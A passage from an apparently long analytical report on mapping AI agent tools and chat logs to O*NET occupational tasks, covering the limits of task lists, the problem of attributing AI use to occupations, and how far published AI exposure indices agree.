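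The strict test therefore measures how developers package their software as well as how much work agents can do. It excludes a tool that handles one step while a person coordinates the rest, but the tool's description doesn't show whether a person or an agent will coordinate. In the invoice example, the agent does. A tool that clicks buttons in a web browser raises the same problem, because it executes no bookkeeping task by itself but could help an agent do most of them.

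Stein's question has the opposite weakness, because it assigns an occupation even to tools with no counterpart in human work. In one of Stein's tables, a server for configuring agents' connections to tools is rated low stakes, while one for configuring delegation to agents is rated high stakes. Both ratings come from the occupations the classifier happened to match to the servers. Cohere would probably have put both servers with the infrastructure for running agents, where no occupation's score would apply.

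The studies also explain the poor fit differently. Stein blames the "extreme specificity" of O*NET tasks, since many MCP tools do broader work. Cohere found that categories were more often narrower than a task than broader. Both could be right, because a server that runs a company's office suite covers far more than one O*NET task, while a tool on that server that sends one email covers far less. The mismatch a researcher sees depends on whether they look at servers or single tools.

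Stein's question is good enough for a rough picture of which fields attract developers, but a claim that agents can perform an occupation's tasks needs a question closer to Cohere's. Software dominates in both studies, and computing accounts for most of the tools that passed Cohere's test. Because the tests are so different, this agreement is some evidence for the pattern. But both studies drew on public directories that programmers use heavily, which may overstate software's share.

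### How old the task list is

Some of the mismatch could simply come from an old list. Developers began publishing MCP servers in November 2024, and O*NET changes slowly.

New O\*NET tasks usually start as suggestions from workers. The program asks the workers and experts it surveys to write in tasks that are missing from their occupation's list (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025, *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O\*NET System*). Analysts turn some of these suggestions into statements, and also draw on professional associations and research into new technologies. O\*NET then keeps the statements in a separate file, *Emerging Tasks*, which had 338 new or revised statements in August 2026, compared with 18,838 on the main list. Workers and experts rate the new statements in later rounds of data collection (Dahlke and Putka, 2021, *Streamlining the Identification of Emerging Tasks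 in the O\*NET System*).

An occupation can wait years for one of those rounds. O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* shows that each yearly round from release 24.0 to release 30.0 refreshed the task ratings for 78 to 100 occupations. At that pace, updating all 923 occupations once would take nine to twelve years. The August 2026 release was much larger, with new task ratings for 205 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026).

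O*NET has published only two rounds of new task ratings since November 2024, covering 78 and 205 occupations. At least 640 of the 923 occupations therefore have task ratings from before MCP existed, or no ratings. O*NET counts all 923 as updated in 2025, but that count includes any kind of change, such as a new list of related occupations.

The main task list has also shrunk by more than 800 statements since release 24.1 in 2019, when it had 19,695, even though its ratings have been updated. This is partly because occupations were reorganised and the rule for keeping a task became stricter. Before release 29.0, a statement stayed on the list if at least 10 percent of respondents found it relevant to their job. The threshold is now 25 percent. If a fifth of bookkeepers spent part of their week reviewing an agent's postings, the old rule would have kept a statement about that work, but the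 new one would remove it. The stricter rule makes sense for a career guide, since jobseekers want to know what most people in an occupation do, but it is poorly suited to catching new kinds of work early.

The O\*NET program can list new tasks faster than it usually does. *Adding Drone-Specific Tasks to the O\*NET Database* (Lewis, Gregory and Morris, 2025) describes a pilot in which ChatGPT suggested drone-related tasks, analysts reviewed them, and experts in the occupations validated them. Release 29.3 then listed emerging drone tasks for 55 occupations. The program could do the same for work with AI agents. However, Stein matched tools only to the main task list, so a map made that way would not include the new tasks until the program moved them to that list.

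The list's age matters more for some kinds of work than for others. Matching an invoice to an order form is much the same work as it was in 2019, so an old task statement still describes it well. If Cohere's categories are roughly right, updating the list would help with the 35 categories of new work and the tools for running agents, but it would do little for the 1,104 categories of familiar work that are finer or broader than O*NET's tasks.

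The age of the task list matters more for people who work alongside agents. Someone who approves an agent's payments or sorts out its exceptions may not need an MCP tool to do it, so Cohere's collection might not record that work. The small number of new categories is therefore weak evidence that agents have created little new work for people. A survey of workers could detect such work, and O*NET includes write-in questions for this purpose, but the survey would take a long time to reach every occupation.

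### In defence of the list

The list is meant to describe human work, and a low match rate doesn't show that it does so badly. Putka and colleagues call the database a "well-structured starting point" for studying AI's effect on work. Unlike a list built around tools, a list of human tasks keeps human work as the standard of comparison. If researchers wrote a new statement for every kind of tool, nearly every tool would match something, but a match would no longer show whether the tool does anything that people are paid to do.

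Tools that fail Cohere's test can also be informative. Suppose developers have built tools for opening invoices, finding orders and comparing the two, but none for settling a disagreement with a supplier. The three existing tools would fail the test, but together they would show fairly precisely which parts of the bookkeeper's task agents can take over. Giving all three the single label "bookkeeping" would hide this.

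Cohere's figure leaves out the MCP servers that companies build for their own systems and never publish. Cohere thinks these private tools probably lean toward the back-office processes that O*NET describes. The invoice agent's connection to its company's accounting software could easily be one of them. Cohere argues that its count can only err by missing tools, so 2.6 percent is "best read as a floor".

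That argument works for the number of matching tools, if the model's matches are correct, but not for the percentage, because private tools would add to the total as well as to the matches. If fewer than 2.6 percent of private tools executed a recorded task, including them would lower the figure. Private tools may well match more often, as Cohere expects, but a company that builds tools for its own staff could also split the work into small steps, as public developers do.

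### Building a list from agents' logs

Logs of what agents do would be better evidence than descriptions of their tools. Researchers would need complete logs from companies in several industries. They would divide each log into finished pieces of work, so that reconciling 40 invoices counted as one piece rather than a few hundred tool calls. They would then group similar pieces without referring to O*NET, and ask people who do that kind of work to describe each group in a sentence.

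They would compare the new list with the old one only after that. At least two people would judge independently whether each group matched one O*NET statement, part of one, several or none. They should report the results by session as well as by group, so that common kinds of work have more influence than rare ones.

If most sessions matched a single task statement, Cohere's low figure would largely result from judging tools one at a time, and O*NET would be a usable list for agents. If most still covered several statements or none, researchers would need a different list or have to settle for O*NET's broader work activities. If many sessions had no match, the O*NET program could also use them to identify tasks to add.

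Stein has tried a small version of this with public server descriptions. He grouped them without using O*NET, and the resulting clusters, such as trading, e-commerce, music and weather, fitted under the map's 12 headings. But the descriptions only show what developers expected their servers to do. Logs are needed to see what agents did with them.

The result would still depend on where researchers divided the logs. If they divided bookkeeping by invoice, more pieces of work would look smaller than an O*NET task, and if they divided it by month, nearly every piece would cover several tasks. They would have to repeat the comparison with shorter and longer pieces and report how much the match rate changed.

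## Can a task label show whose job is affected?

Even with the right task list and a perfect classifier, researchers couldn't tell from a task label whose job an agent has changed. "Whose job" can mean the job of the person using the agent, or the job that has traditionally included the work. These are the same when a bookkeeper runs an invoice agent, but they differ when a restaurant owner runs it, because the work has traditionally been part of a bookkeeper's job.

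### Activities without their purpose

An O*NET task statement describes an activity and the purpose it serves in one occupation. A classifier can usually recognise the activity from the text of a chat, but it rarely has the user's occupation, and without that the purpose is often unclear. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the example of an economics professor who asks a chatbot to help analyse data for a research project. Under O*NET, the professor is doing "Research topics in area of expertise", one of the ten most important activities for that occupation. A classifier might instead choose an activity about analysing data to find trends, which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

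Bick and colleagues avoided this problem by surveying workers. They asked about AI and work tasks in four waves of the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64, between August 2025 and May 2026. About 5,000 people answered each wave, and the researchers could identify the jobs of nearly 14,000 respondents in all.

Each worker typed in a job title and could pick a match from a list of suggestions. Those who didn't pick one chose from five likely occupations that software proposed, and the researchers dropped the 4 percent of workers who rejected all five. Workers then saw the ten most important detailed work activities in their occupation and ticked the ones they did. Those who used generative AI at work also ticked the activities they regularly used it for. To rank the activities by importance, the researchers averaged O*NET's importance ratings for the tasks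 behind each one.

A list of ten activities leaves out much of anyone's work. Bick and colleagues compared how common each activity was in their survey with an estimate from O*NET's full lists and national employment. The correlation was 0.88, so the short lists don't badly distort the overall mix. Their method misses AI that workers don't notice, such as automatic writing suggestions, and it records whether a worker uses AI for an activity but not how much.

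### Fifteen percent of messages, 2.4 percent of workers

They then compared the survey with published task labels for ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The table gives the most common activity in each source and its share of all AI use in that source. The last column gives the share of US workers whose occupation includes the activity in O*NET.

| Activity | Survey (%) | ChatGPT (%) | Claude (%) | Copilot (%) | Workers (%) |
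|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | 0.1 | 15.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Designing computer systems | 2.0 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 0.1 | 11.5 |
| Gathering information from sources | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 23.2 | 6.6 |
| Directing organizational operations | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 43.0 |

Far more than 2.4 percent of workers edit documents. For most occupations, O*NET includes editing in larger tasks such as preparing reports or drafting legal documents. If a lawyer asks ChatGPT to tighten a brief, the request may therefore be labeled as editing, and a researcher who infers the occupation from the label would attribute the request to one of the few occupations that list editing separately.

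Heavy use by the few occupations that list editing as an activity can't plausibly explain the gap. About 45 percent of workers in those occupations use AI for editing, and they make up roughly 2.5 percent of all workers who use AI. To produce the 15 percent of ChatGPT messages labeled as editing, they would have to send about six times as many messages on editing alone as the average user sends on everything. Most of the messages with this label must have come from other people.

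Generic labels also make use look more concentrated in the chat data than in the survey. The ten most common activities account for 53 percent of use in the ChatGPT data, 46 percent in the Claude data and 61 percent in the Copilot data, but only 22 percent in the survey. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupation shares built from chat labels are probably inaccurate, and suggest that a list of basic activities may work better than O*NET's tasks for classifying chats.

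The survey has the opposite weakness, so it isn't a neutral standard for what people do with AI. Respondents could tick editing only if it was among their occupation's top ten tasks, which is why editing's share is so low, but managers could tick "Direct organizational operations" after using AI for almost anything. The survey is therefore better evidence about who uses AI than about what they use it for.

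The three chat sources are also only weakly correlated with one another, at between 0.08 and 0.38 across the 332 intermediate activities. Their users and definitions of a chat differ, and Bick and colleagues couldn't measure how much each difference contributes. Grouping the activities into nine broad O*NET categories raised the correlation with the survey to 0.58 for ChatGPT and 0.56 for Claude, but only to 0.20 for Copilot.

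Handa and colleagues' two labelling methods agreed on broad occupational categories, but neither used the user's occupation, so both could make the same mistake.

Even the correct occupation identifies only a group of workers. In the survey, no activity had an AI adoption rate above 70 percent among the people who do it. The activity alone explained about 11 percent of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it, while the activity and the worker's identity together explained 44 percent.

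### When the company knows the user's job

*Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) uses OpenAI data that most chat studies lack, namely users' stated departments or roles. It covers more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from US users in eight groups: customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing and sales. A model assigned each message to one detailed work activity, using up to nine earlier messages as context, and the researchers compared that activity with the user's stated job.

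They sorted the messages into three categories:

- **Generic, 61.5 percent:** the activity resembles work that O*NET links to most of the occupation groups. Chin and Richmond also moved some activities here by hand, including editing.
- **Within occupation, 21.8 percent:** O*NET links the activity to the user's own occupation, or its description is very similar to one that O*NET does link.
- **Cross-occupation, 16.8 percent:** everything else, meaning work that belongs to another of the eight groups.

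Excluding generic messages, 43.5 percent of messages belonged to an occupation other than the sender's. The share was 77 percent for customer-experience staff, 75 percent for designers, 56 percent for legal staff, and 28 percent for the lowest of the eight groups. A researcher with only the labels could have placed at most 56.5 percent of the occupation-specific messages in the right group.

The sample isn't representative of the US workforce. The job information came from ChatGPT Business accounts, while the messages came from the same people's individual accounts, so the results may not hold for company systems. Chin and Richmond also dropped occupation-specific messages that fell outside the eight groups, such as those about healthcare, which probably lowers the cross-occupation share. The unit is a message, so a designer's 30 short questions about a spreadsheet outweigh one long request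 for a logo.

Some messages counted as cross-occupation also look like ordinary work for the user's own occupation. The task "Discuss goods or services information with customers or patrons" is classed as customer-experience work, and it accounts for 70.8 percent of marketing users' messages in that group. Marketers who tell customers about a product are arguably doing marketing. Similarly, many of designers' cross-occupation messages involve creating marketing materials, which plenty of designers would consider part of their job.

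The 43.5 percent therefore partly reflects people taking on new work and partly O*NET's overly narrow definitions of occupations. Among users with a typical number of messages, the cross-occupation share was 18.9 percent in workspaces with two to five seats and 16.3 percent in those with more than 100. This fits the idea that people are taking on new work, perhaps because small firms have fewer specialists to ask. But among heavy users, the share did not decline steadily with workspace size. The explanation hardly matters for a task map, because in either case the occupation attached to the label isn't the user's.

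### Dividing 1,000 records among three jobs

When several occupations share a label, the researcher also needs a rule for dividing the records among them. Few O*NET task statements appear in more than one occupation, so a classifier that assigns a record to a single statement usually assigns it to an occupation too, without an explicit rule. Researchers who use O*NET's broader activities have to choose a rule explicitly.

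Suppose 1,000 agent logs are labeled "reconcile payments with invoices", a task that three occupations share. The 1.6 million bookkeepers spend 5 percent of their time on it, the 300,000 billing clerks spend 40 percent, and the 100,000 payroll clerks spend 10 percent. (These figures are invented, though 1.6 million is close to the real number of bookkeepers.) That time is equivalent to 80,000 full-time bookkeepers, 120,000 billing clerks and 10,000 payroll clerks.

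| Rule | Bookkeepers | Billing clerks | Payroll clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 333 | 333 | 333 |
| By employment | 800 | 150 | 50 |
| By total time spent | 381 | 571 | 48 |
| All to the closest occupation | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

Each rule contains an assumption about who uses agents. Dividing by employment assumes that a payroll clerk is as likely as a bookkeeper to have started the agent in a given log. Dividing by time assumes that people use agents equally for each hour they spend on the activity. Dividing equally implies that payroll clerks use agents 16 times as much per person as bookkeepers, which is implausible. The 1,000 logs contain no evidence for any of these assumptions, and if restaurant owners started most of the agents, all four rows are wrong.

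Published studies use several of these rules. Handa and colleagues divide a shared task equally. When Chin and Richmond needed to assign an activity to a single group but O*NET linked it to several, they chose the group in which it had the most weight. *How are AI agents used?* aggregates from tasks to occupations "proportionally", which could fit more than one of the rules.

Time spent seems the most sensible basis for weighting an occupation's tasks, but O*NET doesn't record task durations. Weighting all tasks equally would be a poor substitute, because the top three account for about 31 percent of an occupation's labour on average, even if all tasks take equally long to perform, as Bouquet and Sheffi assume.

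Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, tried to estimate the missing durations. They had a language model compare pairs of tasks and judge which takes longer to do once. They then solved for durations that fit those rankings and O*NET's frequency data and add up to a normal working day in each occupation.

The choice of weights can change the results considerably. Eloundou and colleagues count a supplemental task half as much as a core one, and under those weights 44 percent of massage therapists' tasks are exposed to AI. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that those tasks, such as keeping treatment records, take up only 16 percent of the therapists' time. Weighting by time also replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. The time estimates depend on a language model's judgement, though the researchers collected data from workers in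 several occupations to check them.

In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) try to correct a task map after the records have been divided among occupations. Computing occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of enterprise ones, but only 3.4 percent of US employment. Yin and Ogut treat the difference as a sign of who uses the platform and reweight the exposure scores to match employment. This reduced the estimated effect of AI exposure on employment by 42 percent with Copilot data and 93 percent with Claude data.

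The adjustment shows how much an employment estimate can depend on the source of the records. It is less convincing as a correction for who the users are, because the occupation shares come from task labels. A marketing manager's question about a broken website may count as computing, so Yin and Ogut are correcting for a user base that nobody observed. In their hypothetical example, a retraining fund that followed the platform data would send 39 percent of its money to occupations that don't rank as exposed once the data are weighted by employment.

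### Agents with no user in view

In a chat, a researcher can look for clues about the person typing. The invoice agent might start at two o'clock every morning from a company account, with no prompt from anyone. An IT contractor may have set it up, a clerk may read the list of exceptions, and the owner may save money, so a better guess at the user's occupation doesn't help when it isn't clear which of them is the user.

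Agents also tend to do other professions' work by writing software. Suppose a lawyer has an agent write and run a script that pulls the renewal dates out of 600 leases. The log is full of file edits and code, so a classifier will probably label it as software development. If the firm would otherwise have paid a programmer, the label matches the job that lost some work. If a paralegal would have read the leases, the label is wrong about whose job is affected. If nobody would have done the work, no existing job has lost anything. Chin and Richmond likewise point out that their data don't show whether users could have done the work without AI.

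A single request to an agent may also cover several jobs. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) compares two Perplexity products: Search, which answers questions, and Computer, an agent that carries out whole projects. Computer queries involved an average of 3.81 O*NET task statements, as identified by a language model, against 2.38 for Search queries. A request to build a dashboard for a financial model, for example, draws on design, mathematics and accounting. A map that allows one label per record would keep only one of these.

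The same study found that 59 percent of Computer queries fell outside the user's occupation, compared with 50 percent of Search queries. It classifies both the user and the query, but it infers the user's occupation from the topics they searched for most often before they started using Computer. A patient who keeps looking up a diagnosis could therefore count as a healthcare worker.

That method also makes the comparison between the products uneven. A user's "occupation" is their most common search topic, so their searches will match it fairly often. The labeling also differed, with Search queries labeled by topic and Computer queries labeled directly by a language model. The nine-point gap is therefore only weak evidence that agents lead people further outside their jobs.

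In the Search data, digital technology was the most common outside field for every other group of users. This suggests that people in all sorts of jobs look up technical questions, which helps explain why computing is so prominent in task maps.

In Perplexity's earlier study of its Comet browser, Yang and colleagues also inferred occupations from what people asked. They combined a sample of each user's recent queries and had a classifier assign the user a career cluster. The roughly 30 percent of agent queries that they attribute to digital technology workers therefore came from people whose questions looked like those of computing workers. They also left out enterprise users, whose employers would be more likely to know their jobs.

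Researchers can at least record when a label is a guess. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, assigns each test problem to a family of occupations and adds a confidence level based on how well the problem matches the family's keywords and typical software. The problems with low confidence are mostly generic file management and formatting, which could belong to several families. Agents also do this work in nearly every office job. The benchmark uses the confidence levels only to audit the mapping, so problems with low confidence count as much as the others in its economic weighting.

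### Linking logs to known occupations

To settle the question, researchers need agent logs from people whose jobs they already know. Employers could supply job codes from personnel records, or survey respondents could agree to share their logs. OpenAI has shown that this can work without anyone reading the messages, but only for chats from eight groups of office workers. A better sample would include agent logs and cover nurses, shop managers and builders as well as marketers.

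Researchers would label each log twice, once from its contents alone and once with the user's occupation attached. A table comparing the two sets of labels would show, for example, how many logs labelled as software came from lawyers. It would also show how far each rule for dividing shared tasks was from the actual split among occupations. If 60 percent of the users whose logs were labelled as reconciliation were billing clerks, dividing that label by time would be reasonable, but dividing it equally would not.

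For scheduled agents, the researchers would have to ask the company who set the agent up, who uses its output, and who, if anyone, did the work before. The last answer comes closest to identifying whose job is affected, and neither logs nor job codes contain it.

If the table were similar across companies, researchers could use it to correct maps built from anonymous logs. It might vary, though, since the cross-occupation share in the OpenAI figures ranged from 28 to 77 percent across just eight groups. If it does, a label without a known user would be evidence about the kind of work agents do, and any claim about a particular occupation would need its own linked records.

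## Do exposure indices agree with one another?

Most exposure indices avoid the problem of unknown users because they start from the occupation and assess what AI could do with its work. Nobody can observe exposure directly, so one way to check the scores is to compare indices that different teams built by different methods. The indices mostly agree on which jobs are more exposed, but their estimates of how many people hold exposed jobs sometimes differ by tens of millions.

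### Seven ways to score a job

Three of the best-known indices are older than ChatGPT. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compares them with newer ones. In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had paid online crowd workers score work by its suitability for machine learning. Webb's index, from a 2019 working paper, uses software instead of raters to collect verb-noun pairs from AI patents and look for the same pairs in O*NET's task statements. If many AI patents mentioned matching invoices, the bookkeepers' score would rise. Felten and colleagues (2021) started from abilities instead of tasks. They had crowd workers rate how closely AI applications, such as image recognition, relate to human abilities, then combined those ratings with the abilities each occupation needs.

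People still use these indices, though they are dated. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used Felten's scores, and later those of Eloundou and colleagues, to identify the occupations where generative AI was most likely to affect employment. Cohere (2026) warned in June that people were also using the 2023 Eloundou scores in decisions about workers outside the United States.

Two newer indices draw on records of how people use AI. Microsoft's applicability score, by Tomlinson and colleagues, is higher when people successfully use AI for more of an occupation's activities. Anthropic's observed exposure, which Massenkoff and McCrory introduced in March 2026, combines records of Claude use with the Eloundou ratings. A task scores zero unless it has at least 100 work-related uses in the records and an Eloundou score of 0.5 or higher. A task that meets both conditions scores 0.5 if people used Claude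 only as an assistant, and up to 1 if they had Claude do the whole task. The average score across occupations is 0.08.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) combine five existing sources, three that estimate what AI could do and two that record what people did with Claude and Copilot. The bureau converted the scores to percentile ranks, combined the ranks using medians, and used clustering to sort occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. TechInformed counts 206 detailed occupations in the top category.

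| Index | What it asks | Who or what rates | Date | AI system assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability for machine learning | Does the work suit machine learning? | Crowd workers | 2018 | Machine learning of the time |
| Webb | Do AI patents describe the job's tasks? | Text-matching software | 2019 | Whatever the patents describe |
| Felten and colleagues | Do AI applications relate to the abilities the job needs? | Crowd workers | 2021 | Applications such as image recognition |
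| Eloundou and colleagues | Could AI halve the time a task takes? | People and GPT-4 | 2023 | A language model, alone or with added software |
| Microsoft's applicability score | For how much of the job do people use AI successfully? | A language model reading chats | 2025 | Bing Copilot in 2024 |
| Observed exposure | Which feasible tasks do people bring to Claude, and how automated is the use? | Usage records and the Eloundou ratings | March 2026 | Claude in 2025 |
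| US government categories | Where does the job rank on five other measures? | Medians and clustering | August 2026 | Several, with none later than mid-2023 in the three capability sources |

Percentile ranks make very different scores comparable, but they discard the overall level of exposure. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation, every occupation would keep its category. An occupation could even drop a category while AI got better at its tasks, if AI improved faster in other occupations. The bureau says its categories are relative and don't forecast job losses. It puts both web developers and customer service representatives in the top category, but projects that by 2035 employment will grow by nearly 4 percent for the developers and fall by 5 percent for the representatives.

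### How the Eloundou rubric turns tasks into a score

The Eloundou index is the benchmark for most later ones, and several reuse its labels. A rater asks whether access to AI would let a worker finish a task in half the time or less, with no loss of quality, and chooses one of four labels:

- **E0:** AI would not save that much time.
- **E1:** A general-purpose language model alone would.
- **E2:** The model alone would not, but extra software built on it would.
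- **E3:** The saving depends on the AI being able to interpret or produce images.

An E1 task scores 1 and an E0 task scores 0. E2 tasks, where the saving depends on further software, get a weight from 0 to 1. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) describes the three versions of the index that Eloundou and colleagues published, with E2 weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. Mouchel and colleagues use 0.5 as the standard weight and apply it to E3 as well.

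For example, raters might label a job's four tasks, which take equal time, E1, E2, E2 and E0. If E2 tasks have a weight of 0, the job scores (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.25. With a weight of 0.5 it scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or 0.50, and with a weight of 1 it scores 0.75, although the job, the AI and the labels are the same. If a researcher counts everyone in occupations that score above 0.5 as exposed, the people in this job count only if the weight is more than 0.5.

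The line between E1 and E2 also depends on the workplace. Under Mouchel and colleagues' 2026 version of the rubric, the AI may use websites and office programs through the worker's own login. Invoice matching could therefore be E1 if the bookkeeper's accounting program runs in a browser, but it is E2 if the AI needs a custom connection to the company's accounting system. O*NET describes the task in the same sentence for both workplaces, so the rater has to guess which setup is more typical.

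### Between 5.5 and 74 million workers

In a November 2026 experiment, Mouchel and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. Seven open-weight models from six developers each rated all 18,796 occupation-task pairs twice. In one run, the prompt contained only descriptions of the occupation, the task and the activities it belongs to. The other run added context consisting of news and research passages, six O*NET survey ratings of working conditions, and instructions to split the task into two to five steps and judge it by the steps that take most of the time.

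Mouchel and colleagues then combined the seven ratings in two ways. They took a simple average, and they also built a calibrated version in which a statistical fit gave more influence to the models whose ratings best matched Claude usage. Applying both methods to each of the two context conditions gave four indices to compare with the 2023 benchmark.

At the standard weight, the four indices put between 30.1 and 69.0 million US workers in occupations that score above 0.5. The highest figure came from the simple average without context. Calibration alone cut it to 49.9 million, context alone to 39.0 million, and the two together to 30.1 million. The benchmark's figure is 36.2 million. Changing the weight moved the totals even further:

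| Weight on E2 and E3 | Benchmark (millions of workers) | Context, simple average (millions) | Context, calibrated (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Whether the calibrated index shows less exposure than the benchmark depends on the weight. At a weight of 0.5, it has 6.1 million fewer exposed workers, and at 0 it has 3.1 million more. The benchmark changes most with the weight because GPT-4 labelled 41 percent of tasks E2 or E3. With context, each of the seven newer models used those labels for only 12 to 24 percent of tasks, and six of them chose E1 more often than GPT-4 had.

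Part of the swing comes from counting workers above a cutoff. When the weight increases from 0.25 to 0.5, the benchmark's average score per worker rises from 0.249 to 0.352, but its count of exposed workers more than triples because many workers are in occupations that score close to 0.5. The averages are a better guide than the counts to how far two indices differ.

The indices seem to disagree partly about what AI can do, although Mouchel and colleagues conclude that the main difference from the benchmark is how much weight to give software that doesn't exist yet. Even when both indices give that software full weight, they are 29 million workers apart, because their task labels differ. GPT-4's labels imply that added software could halve the time it takes to negotiate a labour agreement or inspect a building site, while those from the newer models, which were given context, do not. Evidence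 about what AI could do on such tasks can help assess these labels.

Calibration also reflects real use less than its name suggests. Only 7.6 percent of the tasks had any positive usage score, so calibration mostly fitted the models to zeros and favoured the one that gave the lowest ratings, Qwen3. It received 51 percent of the total weight, and two other models received none. Mouchel and colleagues explain this and recommend the uncalibrated index for describing what AI can do.

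### Which jobs moved, and what they pay

The calibrated index with context lowered the scores of 65 percent of occupations by at least 0.05 and raised those of 7 percent by at least 0.05. General pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05, while market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89 and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86. Scores rose in only two of the 22 major occupational groups, legal work (0.49 to 0.60) and business and financial operations (0.52 to 0.55).

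Some tasks within a single job moved in opposite directions. GPT-4 had labelled both preparing legal briefs and presenting cases to juries as E2. The new index moved lawyers' briefs up to E1 and their courtroom work down to E0, which is more believable than giving both the same label. The index also has obvious mistakes. For example, it moved maintaining a professional licence from E0 to E1, although the licensing authority's own process takes most of the time.

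Exposure also shifted toward better-paid workers. Among the lowest-paid fifth, the share in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 4.7 percent (about 1.2 million people) under the benchmark to 0.5 percent (about 130,000). Among the highest-paid fifth, it rose from 34.2 percent (about 8.9 million) to 38.4 percent (about 10 million). If a government offered retraining to everyone above that cutoff, switching from the benchmark would cut the number of eligible workers in the lowest-paid fifth by almost 90 percent.

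The average scores changed less. They fell from 0.177 to 0.086 for the lowest-paid fifth and from 0.498 to 0.418 for the highest-paid fifth, so the gap stayed at about 0.3. But the ratio of the top fifth's exposure to the bottom fifth's rose from 2.8 to 4.9. Calibration contributed more to this rise than context did. Claude's users do a lot of well-paid office work, so fitting the index to their behaviour shifts exposure toward jobs like theirs.

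Mouchel and colleagues list several other limits. Their models are fairly small, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and may underrate what larger systems can do. Each model rated each task only once per run, so the experiment can't show how much a model's ratings would vary on repetition. The usage data are not independent of the benchmark, because Anthropic's formula gives zero to any task that GPT-4 rated E0. Finally, the four new indices differ from the 2023 benchmark in models, rubric and prompt all at once, so they can be compared with one another much more cleanly than with the benchmark.

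### Agreement on the order of jobs

Henseke and colleagues compared their nine-model ranking of British workers with rankings from older indices. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings put the workers in the same order.

| Older index | Average rank correlation | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues, 2021 | 0.80 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, human ratings | 0.76 | 0.74 to 0.78 |
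| Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4 ratings | 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.78 |
| Felten and colleagues, language models, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Webb, AI | 0.31 | 0.27 to 0.34 |
| Webb, software | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.05 |
| Webb, robots | −0.47 | −0.51 to −0.42 |

Apart from Webb's, the indices agree fairly well, even though Felten's was designed before ChatGPT and used different raters and a different unit of work. This agreement is weaker evidence of validity than the correlations suggest, because the indices share inputs. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* notes that both Felten's and Eloundou's draw on O*NET. They may also share a bias. In July 2026, Rai tested three indices against simple measures of how much thinking and how much manual work a job involves, and concluded that Felten's and Eloundou's are largely the thinking measure under another name. Steele and Cruz cite a study by Lambert and Schindler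 in which exposure to generative AI correlated at 0.7 with whether a job can be done remotely. The indices correlate with one another only slightly more strongly, so much of their agreement may come from measuring desk work.

Rai found that Webb's index doesn't have this problem. That doesn't make it more accurate, since companies may patent AI for work where it never becomes useful, and leave useful applications unpatented. Webb's index is also awkward to compare with others because it uses a 1990 classification of jobs. As a result, *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) could include only 332 occupations when it compared several indices at once, although its own robot index covers 774.

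The indices' agreement on how occupations rank also depends on the weight given to E2 tasks. The calibrated index from the November experiment and the benchmark have a rank correlation of 0.92 across occupations at the standard weight, but only 0.54 when E2 tasks have zero weight.

### Disagreement on the level

Two indices can have a high rank correlation but very different scores. If one index gave every occupation half the score that another did, their rank correlation would be 1, but the lower index would have no occupations above 0.5. Henseke and colleagues' nine models, for example, ranked jobs similarly but differed widely in how many they rated as highly exposed.

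Yin and coauthors found a similar spread when they gave GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same O*NET descriptions and rubric. The models' figures ranged from 14 to 51 percent. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* describes these as shares of the average job's tasks, but in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, one of the researchers describes them as shares of occupations with high direct exposure. Under either description, the highest figure is 3.6 times the lowest.

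According to Northwestern's account, the models' rankings also barely correlated, which conflicts with the nine-model study. Differences in study design may explain some of the conflict. Henseke and colleagues' models rated broad kinds of work and shared one set of importance weights, which would make their rankings more alike. Labelling thousands of separate O*NET tasks leaves models more room to differ. Until someone runs both procedures on the same models, it would be unwise to assume that rankings are always stable.

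The choice of index affects some research findings more than others. The Economic Innovation Group (2025), a US policy research organisation, ran its analysis of AI and employment with five exposure measures from four papers and got similar results each time. But in the IZA article, results linking exposure to local employment reversed when the rating model changed. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, jobs with higher exposure had better working conditions under both Eloundou's and Felten's scores. After adjustment for physical demands, education and training, and wages, the link remained clear only under Felten's.

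Steele and Cruz responded to the disagreement by averaging five indices, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics took a similar approach using medians. Neither method can remove a bias that most of the indices share, such as one toward desk work.

### What the indices assume about autonomy

Most of these indices describe a person who gets help from AI. If a tool halves the time a task takes, a person may still be doing the rest of the work.

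Steele and Cruz's summary table describes the Eloundou score as the share of tasks a language model can fully automate, which is a much stronger claim than the rubric supports.

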